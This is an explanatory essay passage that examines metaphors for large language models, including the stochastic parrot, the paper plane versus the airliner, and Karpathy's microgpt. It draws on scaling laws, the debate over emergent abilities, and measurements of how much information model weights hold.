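Both images are partly true, since a language model does match patterns, and nearly everything it first learns comes from text that people wrote. The problem is often the word *just*, as in "just a parrot" or "just a compressed copy". It adds three claims that each need their own evidence: that the model only memorises, that it cannot cope with anything unlike its training text, and that predicting text is all it aims at.

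In 2022, Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues at Google tested whether a large model was solving mathematics problems from memory. After further training on technical text, the model solved about half the problems in a set of competition mathematics. The researchers searched the training text for the 100 problems on which it did best and found no trace of them. They also changed the wording and numbers in some problems, and the model did no worse. Recall of stored answers is therefore a poor explanation for its success, but the researchers did not look inside the network, so its method remained unknown.

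Other results from that period supported the sceptics. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a prize is behind one of three doors, and a contestant who has picked a door should usually switch after the host opens a losing one. ChatGPT could solve it in 2023, but this proved little because the web contains many explanations. When one user made the doors transparent, so that the contestant could see the prize, ChatGPT detected a change but still got the answer wrong. That was good evidence of shallow learning in that model, but not of a permanent limit. Once people publish such a variant, later models may have been trained on the answer.

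The claim about aims conflates the training task with the trained system, and reinforcement learning has since changed the task too. In 2020, the writer Gwern objected more broadly to the word "just", arguing that any successful explanation of intelligence must reduce it to parts that are not intelligent, so finding simple parts inside a system cannot show that the whole lacks intelligence.

### From arguments to verdicts

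The phrase "stochastic parrot" spread far beyond the paper. The American Dialect Society made it the AI-related word of the year for 2023, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender objected that Altman's comparison belittles people to make bigger claims for machines. Her slides for *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026) list comparing minds with computers as one way AI research and sales dehumanise people. In the 2025 interview, she complained that enthusiasts had turned the phrase into a caricature and then into an insult for other people.

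The Algorithmic Bridge's *On the Dangers of Overused AI Metaphors* had noted the change by 2023. It was sympathetic to supporters of "stochastic parrot" but described the phrase as a way to show which side a writer is on. It said the same of "blurry JPEG".

Bender herself also broadened the claim. In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking it a question to consulting a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. Her remark is fair if it means that pretraining rewards likely text rather than true text. As a claim about accuracy, it was already wrong for GPT-3. A blind guess at the sum of two two-digit numbers would be right about once in 179 tries, because there are 179 possible totals.

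*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, separates seven claims that people now make with the phrase.

| Name in the essay | Claim about LLMs | The essay's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They only follow statistics about which token comes after which | Refuted |
| Unreasoning | Their internal process is not reasoning | Increasingly hard to defend, unless reasoning requires a special ingredient |
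| Optimisation artefact | Their apparent skill is brittle and will fail on unfamiliar cases | Weakening as models improve |
| Frozen knowledge | They cannot really update their beliefs | Fails, or describes a temporary engineering limit |
| Social-normative | They cannot answer for what they say | Survives, but concerns their social status |
| Teleological | They have no goals of their own | Refuted if it is a claim about behaviour |
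| Spiritual | They lack consciousness or a soul | No test of ability can refute it |

The essay's main complaint is that a critic who loses the argument over one claim can switch to another without admitting it. The essay is less fair to the original paper when it links the parrot to the first row, because, as a reader pointed out, Bender and colleagues clearly distinguished n-gram models from transformers. The same reader noted that the list leaves out the main point of the octopus story, which is the missing connection between words and things.

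Even people close to the critique now limit what they call a "stochastic parrot". Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* drops the phrase in favor of "stochastic flocks" for systems made of several cooperating agents. According to the LessWrong essay, a 2026 blog post by Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, excludes "AI systems" as a whole from the label.

### The case for the parrot today

The best defence of "stochastic parrot" is about how people read. Bender told interviewers that when people read a language they know, they take in form and meaning together and can hardly separate them. They therefore imagine a mind behind the words without noticing. Mitchell similarly writes in her post that people who see human-like output immediately make assumptions about what produced it.

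In an example from the 2021 paper, researchers gave GPT-3 a few questions about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force, and it produced a detailed biography of the group's leader, with dates, commands and a seat in parliament. Most readers would assume that someone had looked these details up. *Stochastic Parrots Day*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, lists an engineer's claim that chatbots are sentient among the harms that followed the paper.

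*In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay from February 2026, goes further and calls the phrase a nearly perfect description of how the models work. It grants that they are useful to millions of people and argues against them, especially in schools, because of that usefulness, so it doesn't make the mistake of treating a parrot as worthless. But it describes training as the model making notes in a "statistical word ledger". That is close to describing a table of counts, and n-gram research provides evidence against that picture.

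The strongest reply to the defence is that people do read too much into models, but this tells us nothing about the models themselves. People also see faces in clouds, but that tells us nothing about whether there is a face in a photograph. If the reader supplied all the meaning, as A did for the octopus, a model should fail wherever no sympathetic reader is involved. Yet Claude downloaded and ran GPT-2 for Kelsey Piper, and a reader's goodwill can't make a program run. The warning against reading too much into a model can also lead people to expect too little of it.

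### Meaning and capability

Bender and Koller made two claims that are easy to confuse. One, about capability, is that a system trained only on text "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". This claim can be tested, and GPT-3's arithmetic results were evidence against it. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* notes that models now reason at expert level in contest and research mathematics, so a general claim that they cannot do tasks that seem to require understanding can no longer be defended.

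The other claim is that such a system has not learned meaning, whatever it can do. Test scores may never settle this. The octopus paper discusses translation systems trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if these ever matched ordinary translation systems, it would follow that accurate translation does not require understanding. On this view, even a perfect score would not refute the claim. The position is consistent, but people who hold it can't use "it doesn't understand" to predict which tasks a model will fail.

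What evidence would settle the question depends on what meaning requires. If it requires a link between words and things outside the text, training on images and on the results of running code supplies at least some of that link. Bender and colleagues also suggest a different condition, that the system or the organisation deploying it should be accountable for the truth of the system's output. No benchmark measures this accountability, but a company could partly meet the condition by accepting legal liability for its chatbot's statements, without changing the model.

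## Is a large model a scaled-up toy, as an airliner is a scaled-up paper plane?

The arguments about parrots and JPEGs concern the text a model produces, while people who compare an LLM to a toy program are usually talking about its code. On 12 February 2026 Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published microgpt, a 200-line Python program that trains and runs a tiny LLM. The note at the top of the file reads, "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency."

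If that is right, anyone who can follow 200 lines of Python has seen everything essential about how ChatGPT works. Others have compared the program to a paper plane and ChatGPT to a real aircraft, which suggests that the reader has missed most of how it works.

### What the 200 lines do

The program loads 32,033 first names and treats each letter as a token. The 26 letters, plus one token that marks where a name starts and ends, make a vocabulary of 27. The network has one layer, its lists are 16 numbers long, and it can take in 16 tokens at once. Its 4,192 weights are divided as follows.

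| Part of the network | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| A list for each token | 27 × 16 | 432 |
| A list for each position in the name | 16 × 16 | 256 |
| Attention step | 4 × 16 × 16 | 1,024 |
| Feed-forward step | 2 × 16 × 64 | 2,048 |
| Scores for the next token | 27 × 16 | 432 |

Each training step uses one name. For "emma", the network makes five predictions: the first letter, the three letters after it, and the end of the name. The program averages the five losses and works out how each weight affected the result.

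To find how much each weight affects the loss, Karpathy's program records every addition and multiplication. He gives the example *L* = *a* × *b* + *a*, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, so *L* is 8. A small increase in *a* raises the product by three times as much, because *b* is 3, and raises the second term by the same amount as *a*. The total rate is 3 + 1 = 4, so adding 0.001 to *a* adds about 0.004 to *L*. The program applies the same rule to every operation, working backwards from the loss, until it has a rate for all 4,192 weights. It then adjusts the weights using averages of recent rates, to smooth out the differences between one name and the next.

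A full run has 1,000 steps and takes about a minute on a laptop. Each step uses one name, so the program trains on only 1,000 of the names it has loaded. The loss falls from about 3.3, the value for random guessing among 27 tokens, to about 2.37, which is equivalent to random guessing among 11. The program then generates new names such as "kamon", "karai" and "vialan".

Karpathy notes that a trained network learns that names often start with a consonant and that "q" and "u" go together. Nothing in the code refers to vowels or consonants, so even in a toy model, the knowledge of names is in the weights, not the code.

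Karpathy suggests studying the program in six versions. The first is a table that counts pairs of letters, a 2-gram model. The later versions replace the table with a network and then add automatic gradient calculation, attention and a better method of updating the weights. A reader who works through them can see which changes separate an LLM from the simplest kind of autocomplete.

### What "just efficiency" covers

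Karpathy lists what changes between microgpt and a commercial model. The training data grows from short names to trillions of tokens, tokens become pieces of words, the network gets far wider and deeper, and training takes thousands of processors running for months. He argues that none of this alters the core algorithm, and for pretraining he is largely right. A commercial model uses the same loss, computes its gradients by the same rule, and alternates the same attention and feed-forward steps, with some changes to the details.

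The claim fits reinforcement learning less well. Karpathy describes it as more training on documents, except that the model now writes the documents itself. But microgpt contains no reward. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the program computes a gradient much as before and multiplies it by the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) × ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *r* is again the reward for the model's answer *y* to a question *x*, and ∇ is the list of rates, one for each weight. Adding this would take only a few more lines of code, but they would change what the model learns from, because an answer that earns no reward would have no effect on the weights. The file therefore fully covers pretraining and fine-tuning on examples, but it leaves out training on rewards, which shapes current chatbots.

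The word "just" also leaves out a great deal of engineering. Training time is roughly proportional to the number of weights in use times the number of tokens. In its one-minute run, microgpt makes about 7,000 predictions with 4,192 weights. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token. If a model of that size trained on ten trillion tokens, an illustrative figure, microgpt's code would need more than 60 billion years on the same laptop, over four times the age of the universe. Training a model at this scale is therefore possible only with much greater efficiency.

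Methods that make a large model efficient may not help a small one. One user who posted measurements under Karpathy's file made the program about 250 times faster with a standard numerical library. A graphics processor, the type of chip companies use to train large models, was slower than the library version because starting each calculation took longer than doing it. Another user added a technique from Moonshot AI that changes how layers use the output of earlier ones, but doubted it would have much effect in a network with one layer.

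Karpathy had already published a system between the two extremes. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes it as a complete ChatGPT-style model in about 8,000 lines of code, which is 40 times as many as microgpt has. For about $100, a user can rent eight processors for four hours and train a model that holds an almost coherent conversation.

### A paper plane and a Cessna

Some readers hoped that microgpt would make language models less mysterious. *Demystifying AI*, by the developer Rezha Julio, presented it as a way to see what happens beneath the billions of weights. *MicroGPT in 243 Lines*, by a doctoral student, called it the ultimate tool for moving beyond the idea that LLMs are a "black box".

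The paper plane comparison comes from a reaction to this enthusiasm. In *Karpathy shrunk GPT and now everyone’s missing the point*, Magno wrote that some people were asking whether they could run a startup on the program, and compared this to confusing a paper airplane with a Cessna, a light propeller aircraft: "Same principles, just wildly different end goals." According to a notice under the article, an automated service generated it, so a language model may have come up with the comparison. The comparison circulates informally and has no well-known originator.

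Magno was warning people not to expect too much of microgpt. A writer could use the same image, with an airliner in place of the Cessna, to warn them not to expect too little of ChatGPT. Calling ChatGPT "just 200 lines of code" is like calling an airliner a large piece of folded paper. The physics of flight supports this second use, because the same principles can produce very different behaviour at different sizes.

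Engineers describe the difference with the Reynolds number:

*Re* = *v* × *L* / *ν*

where *v* is the speed, *L* is the length of the wing from front to back, and *ν* is the air's viscosity divided by its density. Take a paper plane with a 12-centimetre wing, flying at 5 metres per second. Near the ground *ν* is about 0.000015 in metric units, so the Reynolds number is 5 × 0.12 / 0.000015 = 40,000. A Boeing 747 cruises at about 250 metres per second with a wing about 8 metres from front to back. In the thin air at that height *ν* is about 0.00004, which gives 250 × 8 / 0.00004 = 50 million. Some paper planes have even lower values. Tokuhiro, Kawashima and Ohtake, in *Measurement of aerodynamic characteristic of a model paper airplane*, tested one in a wind tunnel at 12,300.

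The same equations describe the air around both aircraft. The Reynolds number compares the air's tendency to keep moving with the friction inside it. At the paper plane's 40,000, friction matters more, and the smooth layer of air next to the wing easily breaks away from a curved surface. At the airliner's 50 million, most of that layer is turbulent and follows the curve much better. A thick, curved wing that works well on an airliner would therefore do badly on something the size of a paper plane. Wings generally become less efficient at low Reynolds numbers, as researchers in Singapore noted in a 2009 study quoted in Improbable Research's *Paper Airplanes in Water* (2010). An airliner also flies close to the speed of sound, where shock waves can form on the wing, while a paper plane flies too slowly to produce them.

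The Reynolds number also helps engineers decide when a small test is a good guide. Well below the speed of sound, two objects of the same shape with the same Reynolds number have the same pattern of flow around them, even if one is in air and the other in water. This is why the Singapore researchers could study a paper dart in a water tunnel.

Leif Ristroph, a mathematician at New York University, used thin plastic plates in water to study how sheets of paper glide. He told Bates, in *Cool Science*, that a sheet glides best when its balance point is about halfway between the middle and the front edge. It flutters or tumbles if the weight is closer to the middle, and dives if the weight is too far forward. The position of the balance point matters in an airliner too, but Ristroph said that designing a passenger plane like a sheet of paper would be a horrible idea.

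In good work on small systems, researchers state how far their results apply. *Aerodynamic equilibria and flight stability of plates at intermediate Reynolds numbers* (2024) presents a model of falling paper that strictly covers only flat plates in a middle range of Reynolds numbers, though its general form may suit thin wings more broadly. Researchers who study LLMs have no comparable number for predicting whether a result about a given ability in a small model will hold in a large one.

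### Parts that someone designed

By a commonly quoted Boeing figure, a 747 has about six million parts, roughly half of them fasteners, while a paper plane has one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 670 million times as many as the toy program microgpt. The ratio between the two models is therefore over a hundred times larger than the ratio between the two aircraft. These counts are only a rough guide to complexity, since a weight is one number and an aircraft part may be an elaborately shaped turbine blade.

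A more important difference is where the parts come from. Boeing's engineers and suppliers designed each part for a purpose, recorded its specifications and tested it. If a part breaks, investigators can look up what it was meant to do. Nobody designed the individual weights in Kimi K3, and no document lists their purposes. Comparing an LLM to an airliner corrects the impression that it is simple, but may leave people thinking that someone at the company knows what every part is for.

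Magno makes a related error in writing that AI companies are all building the same car with different paint. This is a fair exaggeration about architectures, which are similar across companies. But in this comparison the weights are only paint, when in fact they determine nearly everything that distinguishes models with the same design.

An older argument about AI compares aircraft with birds. Planes fly without flapping their wings, so a machine might think without working like a brain. Noam Chomsky has used the comparison differently, to separate the engineering question of what planes do from the scientific question of what birds do, as a reader explains in the comments on Aaronson's *On overexcitable children*. On this view, an LLM can be useful and still reveal little about human language. The reader added that the analogy is imperfect because the principles of flight are simpler than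 those of thought. Both arguments compare machines with living things, so they don't help settle whether a large model resembles a small one.

### What small models predict about large ones

The nearest equivalent to the Reynolds number in this field is a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of training text. Open Forum's *Will bigger always mean better?* explains that these laws come from drawing lines through experimental data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula:

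Loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7 / *D*⁰·²⁸

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. No model can get below the first term, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text.

DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. The third term is the larger of the two that developers can reduce, so Gopher had too little text for its size. The researchers then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, using a similar amount of computation. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94, and it did better than Gopher on most tests. The researchers had used experiments on smaller models to predict correctly how to improve a much larger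 one.

Developers had also drawn a wrong conclusion from small experiments two years earlier. In 2020, OpenAI researchers fitted curves to hundreds of small training runs and concluded that most of any extra computing power should go into adding weights. GPT-3 was built this way, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens of training text. That is fewer than two tokens per weight, compared with twenty for Chinchilla. The researchers were right that loss falls steadily with scale, but their estimate of the best balance between model size and training text was far off.

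The formula also breaks down far outside the range of the models it was fitted to, so the scaling line through Gopher and Chinchilla does not extend down to microgpt. With microgpt's 4,192 weights and 7,000 training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 60, while blind guessing among 100,000 tokens would give 11.5. The comparison is loose because microgpt trains on letters, but no sensible model should do that much worse than guessing.

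Karpathy notes that developers still run many smaller experiments to choose the settings for a full training run, because a wrong setting can waste millions of dollars. These test models are much larger than microgpt, and are more like scale models in a wind tunnel than paper planes.

Extrapolating upwards is also risky. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) retells Maciej Cegłowski's story about the 747. Airliners had been getting faster and larger for years, and some people thought that commercial space travel was close. Boeing gave the 747 lower priority than a supersonic airliner, which it cancelled in 1971. Airliners today fly no faster than the 747. Past speeds did not show where the trend would end.

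The sociologist Donald MacKenzie traces part of the confidence in scaling to how the field remembers its past. For decades, supporters of neural networks worked on the margins of AI research and faced sometimes fierce criticism from colleagues who preferred systems built on logical rules. The later success of large networks looks like a vindication, which may encourage people to expect that making them larger will keep working. This history explains some of the enthusiasm, but it is not evidence against the scaling laws, which have to be tested by measurement.

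Some internal mechanisms also carry over from small models to large ones. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic researchers described the induction head, a learned mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came next. If a text has mentioned "Mrs. Taylor" once, an induction head can help predict "Taylor" the next time "Mrs." appears. The researchers worked out how it operates in two-layer models and then found signs of it in much larger ones.

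An induction head normally needs two attention layers. The first records, at each token, which token came before it, and the second searches those records. Microgpt has only one layer, so it cannot contain an induction head of the usual kind. Anyone who treated it as a complete guide to the inner workings of trained networks would miss a mechanism that appears once there is a second layer.

### More is different

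*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) makes the classic argument that a large system can behave in ways its basic laws do not obviously suggest. The physicist Philip Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same simple laws, but he denied that this gives scientists "the ability to start from those laws and reconstruct the universe".

One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom above three hydrogen atoms. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through the triangle of hydrogens and turn the pyramid inside out, which happens about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had observed flipping at any measurable rate in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, is too large for us to expect any flipping, and sugar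 from living things always twists the same way. The same laws apply to all four molecules, but a chemist studying sugar can ignore a process that dominates the behaviour of ammonia.

Superconductivity, in which some cold materials carry current without resistance, shows how hard it can be to work out a material's behaviour from fundamental laws. According to Anderson, physicists knew all the laws they needed for 30 years before they explained it.

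The data scientist Stephen Turner applied this argument to LLMs in *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think* (2026), responding to social media posts that dismissed AI as "just next-token prediction". Turner pointed out that a person is "just" a collection of atoms, which is accurate but useless for explaining anything the person does. Higher-level descriptions can leave out most of the detail and still work. An astronomer can predict the Earth's path around the Sun from the Earth's position and velocity, without knowing the location of every atom.

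Like Gwern's objection to the word "just", this shows only that simple parts do not rule out interesting behaviour in the whole. It does not show that adding more parts will produce such behaviour, since a heap of sand is also a collection of atoms, and adding sand only makes a bigger heap.

The parallel with physics also has limits. Extra weights make a difference only if they have been trained, whereas a crystal forms its structure without training. Anderson warned that there may be no useful parallel between complexity in simple physical systems and in biological or cultural ones. He also thought that analysing a complex system into its parts could be very fruitful, even though building up from basic laws was nearly impossible in practice.

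### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Anderson's title helped inspire a dispute about whether LLMs gain abilities abruptly as they grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

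A critic in Mind Matters (2023) objected that the graphs plotted model size on a logarithmic scale, where each step to the right multiplies the number of weights. Suppose accuracy rises by half a percentage point for every billion weights. A model with one billion weights then scores 0.5%, one with ten billion 5%, and one with a hundred billion 50%. These three points are equally spaced on a logarithmic axis, so the line looks almost flat and then shoots up, although accuracy has risen in proportion to size.

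The objection is right about how the graphs look. But developers do enlarge models by multiples, and Sam Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it. A researcher in this example who had only the one-billion model would see a score of 0.5%, which is easy to mistake for zero, and could still be surprised by the next model, which is ten times larger.

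Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised a more serious objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that many sudden jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer and gives credit only if every token is correct. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its expected score is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the score goes from 0.1% to 11%. It reaches 35% at 0.9 and 60% at 0.95. The model's accuracy on each token improves steadily, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

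GPT-3's score of 10% on five-digit additions could fit this pattern. If a sum has five digits and errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right 63% of the time will get about 10% of the sums right. GPT-3 could therefore have had considerable partial skill despite its low score.

Defenders of emergence can reply that partial credit is often worth little. A bank has no use for a sum with most of its digits right, and a program with one wrong line may not run. For users, the jump in complete answers is real even if something underneath improved gradually. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) also found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain level, even on measures that give partial credit.

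The choice of measure explains many of the sudden jumps, but probably not all. A scaling law can forecast a larger model's loss fairly well, but the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so researchers can't tell from it which tasks the model will be able to do. Finer measures can help when researchers have a series of models that already show partial skill, but they can't extrapolate from a single model as small as microgpt.

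### Why researchers study small models anyway

Toy models are still useful. Ristroph, whose original research on flight was on insects, told Bates that sheets of paper are easier to keep in a laboratory. Small networks are similarly easy to work with. A student can change one line of microgpt, retrain it in a minute and see what happens. People can also examine a small network more completely than they can a model with trillions of weights. One commenter on Karpathy's file checked hand-derived versions of every type of gradient calculation against direct measurement, and the largest error was about one part in a billion.

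Researchers who study small networks often compare them to the pea plants and mice that biologists use. Mendel found rules of inheritance in peas because their traits were easy to separate and count. Mice give more reason for caution, because many treatments that work in them fail in people. When asked about his results, Judah Folkman, whose early drugs shrank tumours in mice, reportedly said that if you were a mouse with cancer, he could probably help you. Claims based on a toy network likewise need to be limited to small networks until someone has tested them in a larger one.

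Karpathy's explanation of false statements goes beyond that limit. He writes that microgpt inventing the name "karia" is the same as ChatGPT confidently stating a false fact, because both produce plausible text and neither has any concept of truth. The comparison is right about the last step, in which each program picks a token at random from its probabilities. But microgpt's output makes no factual claims, and an invented name is exactly what its user wants. ChatGPT uses the same code when it gives the right date for one event and the wrong date for another. The difference must come from its weights or the text it was given, and Karpathy's 200 lines contain neither.

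## How much complexity do the learned weights hold, and does it matter?

A general argument lies behind the paper plane comparison and much of the criticism of "just autocomplete". It has four steps:

1. The code that defines and trains an LLM is short.
2. What a trained model does depends on its weights.
3. The weights are vast, and nobody wrote them.
4. A comparison that covers only the code or the training task therefore gives people little idea of what the system can do.

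Few people dispute the first two steps. Gyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that someone has to write the mathematics as code, and that people usually stack a network's matrices (grids of numbers) in a simple way. Karpathy calls the weights "the knowledge of the model". Linehan (2026) suggests in *Billion-Parameter Theories* that the architecture might be compact and universal, while the weights will always be large and specific to the subject they were trained on.

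The first two steps show that the code leaves something out, but not how much. A thermostat's behaviour also depends on a number its maker didn't choose, the setting on the dial, yet a diagram without that number still explains the thermostat well. The argument therefore depends on how much the weights contain.

### The size of the files

In the toy model microgpt, the learned weights and the written code are roughly the same size. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, and at that rate microgpt's 4,192 weights take up about 8 kilobytes. Its 200 lines of code, at around 45 characters each, take up about 9 kilobytes.

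The French company Mistral released a model with one trillion weights in October 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). At two bytes each, those weights take up two terabytes, more than 200 million times the size of microgpt's code. The download page for Moonshot AI's successor to Kimi K3, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, the same number as Kimi K3. At the same two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes, about the size of 11 million half-megabyte books.

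Commercial code is much longer than 200 lines, so these ratios overstate how much larger the weights are than the code. But even a million lines would take up only about 45 megabytes, and Kimi's weights would still be over 100,000 times larger.

### The shortest description

File size can mislead, because a huge file may contain very little. Mathematicians instead use description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reproduces an object. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition:

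*K*(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

Here *x* is the object written as a string of bits, *U* is a fixed computer, *p* is a program that makes *U* print *x* and stop, and |*p*| is the program's length in bits. Switching to another programming language changes the result by at most a fixed amount.

A million repetitions of "01" fill two million bits, but a one-line program can print them. The digits of pi look random, but a short program can print them too. For a record of fair coin tosses, the chance that some program at least 20 bits shorter than the record can print it is less than one in a million, however long the record is.

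No general method can calculate *K*. A program that outputs a string gives an upper limit on the string's *K*, but lower limits are much harder to prove. In the 1970s, Gregory Chaitin proved that any formal system of mathematics has a threshold above which it can't prove that a particular string's complexity lies. Finzi and colleagues note that this threshold is often no more than a few thousand bits. Researchers therefore can't strictly prove that a given model's weights are complex, and have to rely on experiments and the best compression they can find.

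### How much one weight can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage by training small models on random tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can beat chance only by storing the text itself. The amount of information in the text is also known exactly. If there are 2,048 possible tokens, for example, each one carries 11 bits. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, identifying it takes only one more bit, so the model has supplied the other 10.

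As the researchers added more random text, the amount each model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the space for each weight from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so the extra space added little capacity.

The number of bits stored per weight depends on the experiment. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2, from models trained on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-text experiment with another family of small transformers and found only about 0.8.

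Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at the higher figure of 3.6 bits per weight, it could store only 29 billion bits, or about one bit for every 500 tokens. It may have memorized some famous passages, but it can't contain most of its training text word for word.

### Rounding, pruning and copying

If a model works just as well after someone discards part of its weights, that part was not contributing much. The simplest test is to round the weights. Rounding each one from 16 bits to 4 leaves only 16 possible values and shrinks the file by three quarters.

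Large models score almost as well on benchmarks when their weights are rounded to fewer bits. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports tests on a model with 375 billion weights, which takes up about 760 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. With 4-bit weights, its average on three benchmarks was within a point of the original. It lost 0.74 points only when the developers also rounded the intermediate numbers that the network calculates as it runs. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another large model that kept 99% of its average score when its developers went from 8 bits to 4.

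Small models lose more performance when their weights are stored at lower precision, and they seem to need more of the precision they have. In the K2-Horizon family, the two smallest models, with 3.7 billion and 0.9 billion weights, lost 6.9 and 5.3 points in a format of roughly 4 bits.

Pruning removes weights altogether. Researchers often judge the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next token is as hard as choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) tested SparseGPT and Wanda, two methods commonly used to remove half of a model's weights. Perplexity stayed close to the original for most models, but Wanda raised Falcon 7B's from 20 to 86. *PIP* (2025) reports similar limits for a method that removes larger pieces of a network. Cutting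 10% from a model with 13 billion weights raised its perplexity from 12.4 to 14.0, while cutting 29% from one with 1.3 billion raised it from 17 to 99.

How much of a model can be removed also depends on its use. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) found that removing 30% to 50% of the layers did little harm when researchers then trained the rest to turn passages into lists of numbers for uses such as search. A model that writes text may need those layers.

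Developers can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. In 2019, Victor Sanh and colleagues distilled BERT, an earlier language model from Google, into a model that was 40% smaller and kept 97% of BERT's performance on a set of language tests.

### Describing the training instead of the weights

Even after rounding and pruning, the file size still grows with the number of weights, regardless of what the model has learned. A network with billions of weights that has trained on only a few sentences has learned almost nothing, but its rounded weights would still fill a large file. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by describing how to repeat the training.

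Their method uses two models. A "student" generates several pieces of text, and a "teacher", usually a model trained on real text, selects one. The student trains on that piece, and the process repeats. Anyone who has the untrained student, the training code and a list of the teacher's choices can rerun the process and end up with identical weights. Each choice takes roughly this many bits to record:

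KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) log₂ [*Q*(*x*) / *P*(*x*)]

*Q* is the teacher's probability for a piece of text *x*, and *P* is the student's. Suppose there are only two possible texts. If the teacher assigns them 0.9 and 0.1 and the student assigns them 0.5 each, the formula gives 0.53 bits. If the student already agrees with the teacher, it gives zero. The list therefore records mainly what the student still had to learn.

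With about 20 training tokens per weight, the balance used for Chinchilla, the description took close to one bit per weight. Qiu and colleagues also compared models that had reached the same loss and found that those with more weights had shorter descriptions, so counting weights can rank models' complexity in the wrong order. When the researchers increased the training text along with the model, the total description grew, but more slowly than the number of weights.

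The method describes a student trained to imitate the teacher, not the teacher itself, and the experiments used models far smaller than Kimi K3. The table still applies the rates to 2.8 trillion weights to give a sense of scale.

| Method | Bits per weight | Size for 2.8 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary storage | 16 | 5,600 gigabytes |
| Rounding | 4 | 1,400 gigabytes |
| Storage of random text (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 1,260 gigabytes |
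| Storage of invented facts (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 700 gigabytes |
| Repeating the training (Qiu and colleagues) | about 1 | 350 gigabytes |
| Storage of random text, another model family | 0.8 | 280 gigabytes |

The storage rates are upper limits, and no one has measured how close Kimi K3 comes to them. The rate for repeating the training also falls as models grow, so 350 gigabytes is probably too high. But 280 gigabytes is about 30 million times the size of microgpt's code, so even if the true figure were a thousand times smaller, it would still be about 30,000 times the size of the code.

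### Single weights that matter

Although pruning can remove many weights with little harm, some individual weights matter a great deal. In 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported that setting a single weight to zero, in a model with about seven billion, could raise its perplexity a thousandfold and make its answers no better than guesses. Removing about 7,000 other unusually large weights did far less harm.

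*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that such weights exist in two OLMo models, but did not show that every LLM has them. Removing the largest weights had no effect in two of the models tested, so a critical weight can't be identified by size alone.

These weights show that a network can be fragile, not that it is complex, since one weight takes only 16 bits to write down however much depends on it. But they do qualify the claim that half of a model is dispensable, which is true only if someone chooses the right half to remove.

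### Random weights are just as large

Microgpt's weights file is the same size before and after training, though the untrained program produces only gibberish. A trillion random weights would fill two terabytes and do nothing useful. If they came from coin tosses, their shortest description would also be about two terabytes, probably longer than a trained model's.

This is a sound objection to any argument that infers capability directly from complexity. The experiments by Morris and colleagues support it with trained networks. The models that had stored as much as they could had memorized random tokens, which were of no use for anything else.

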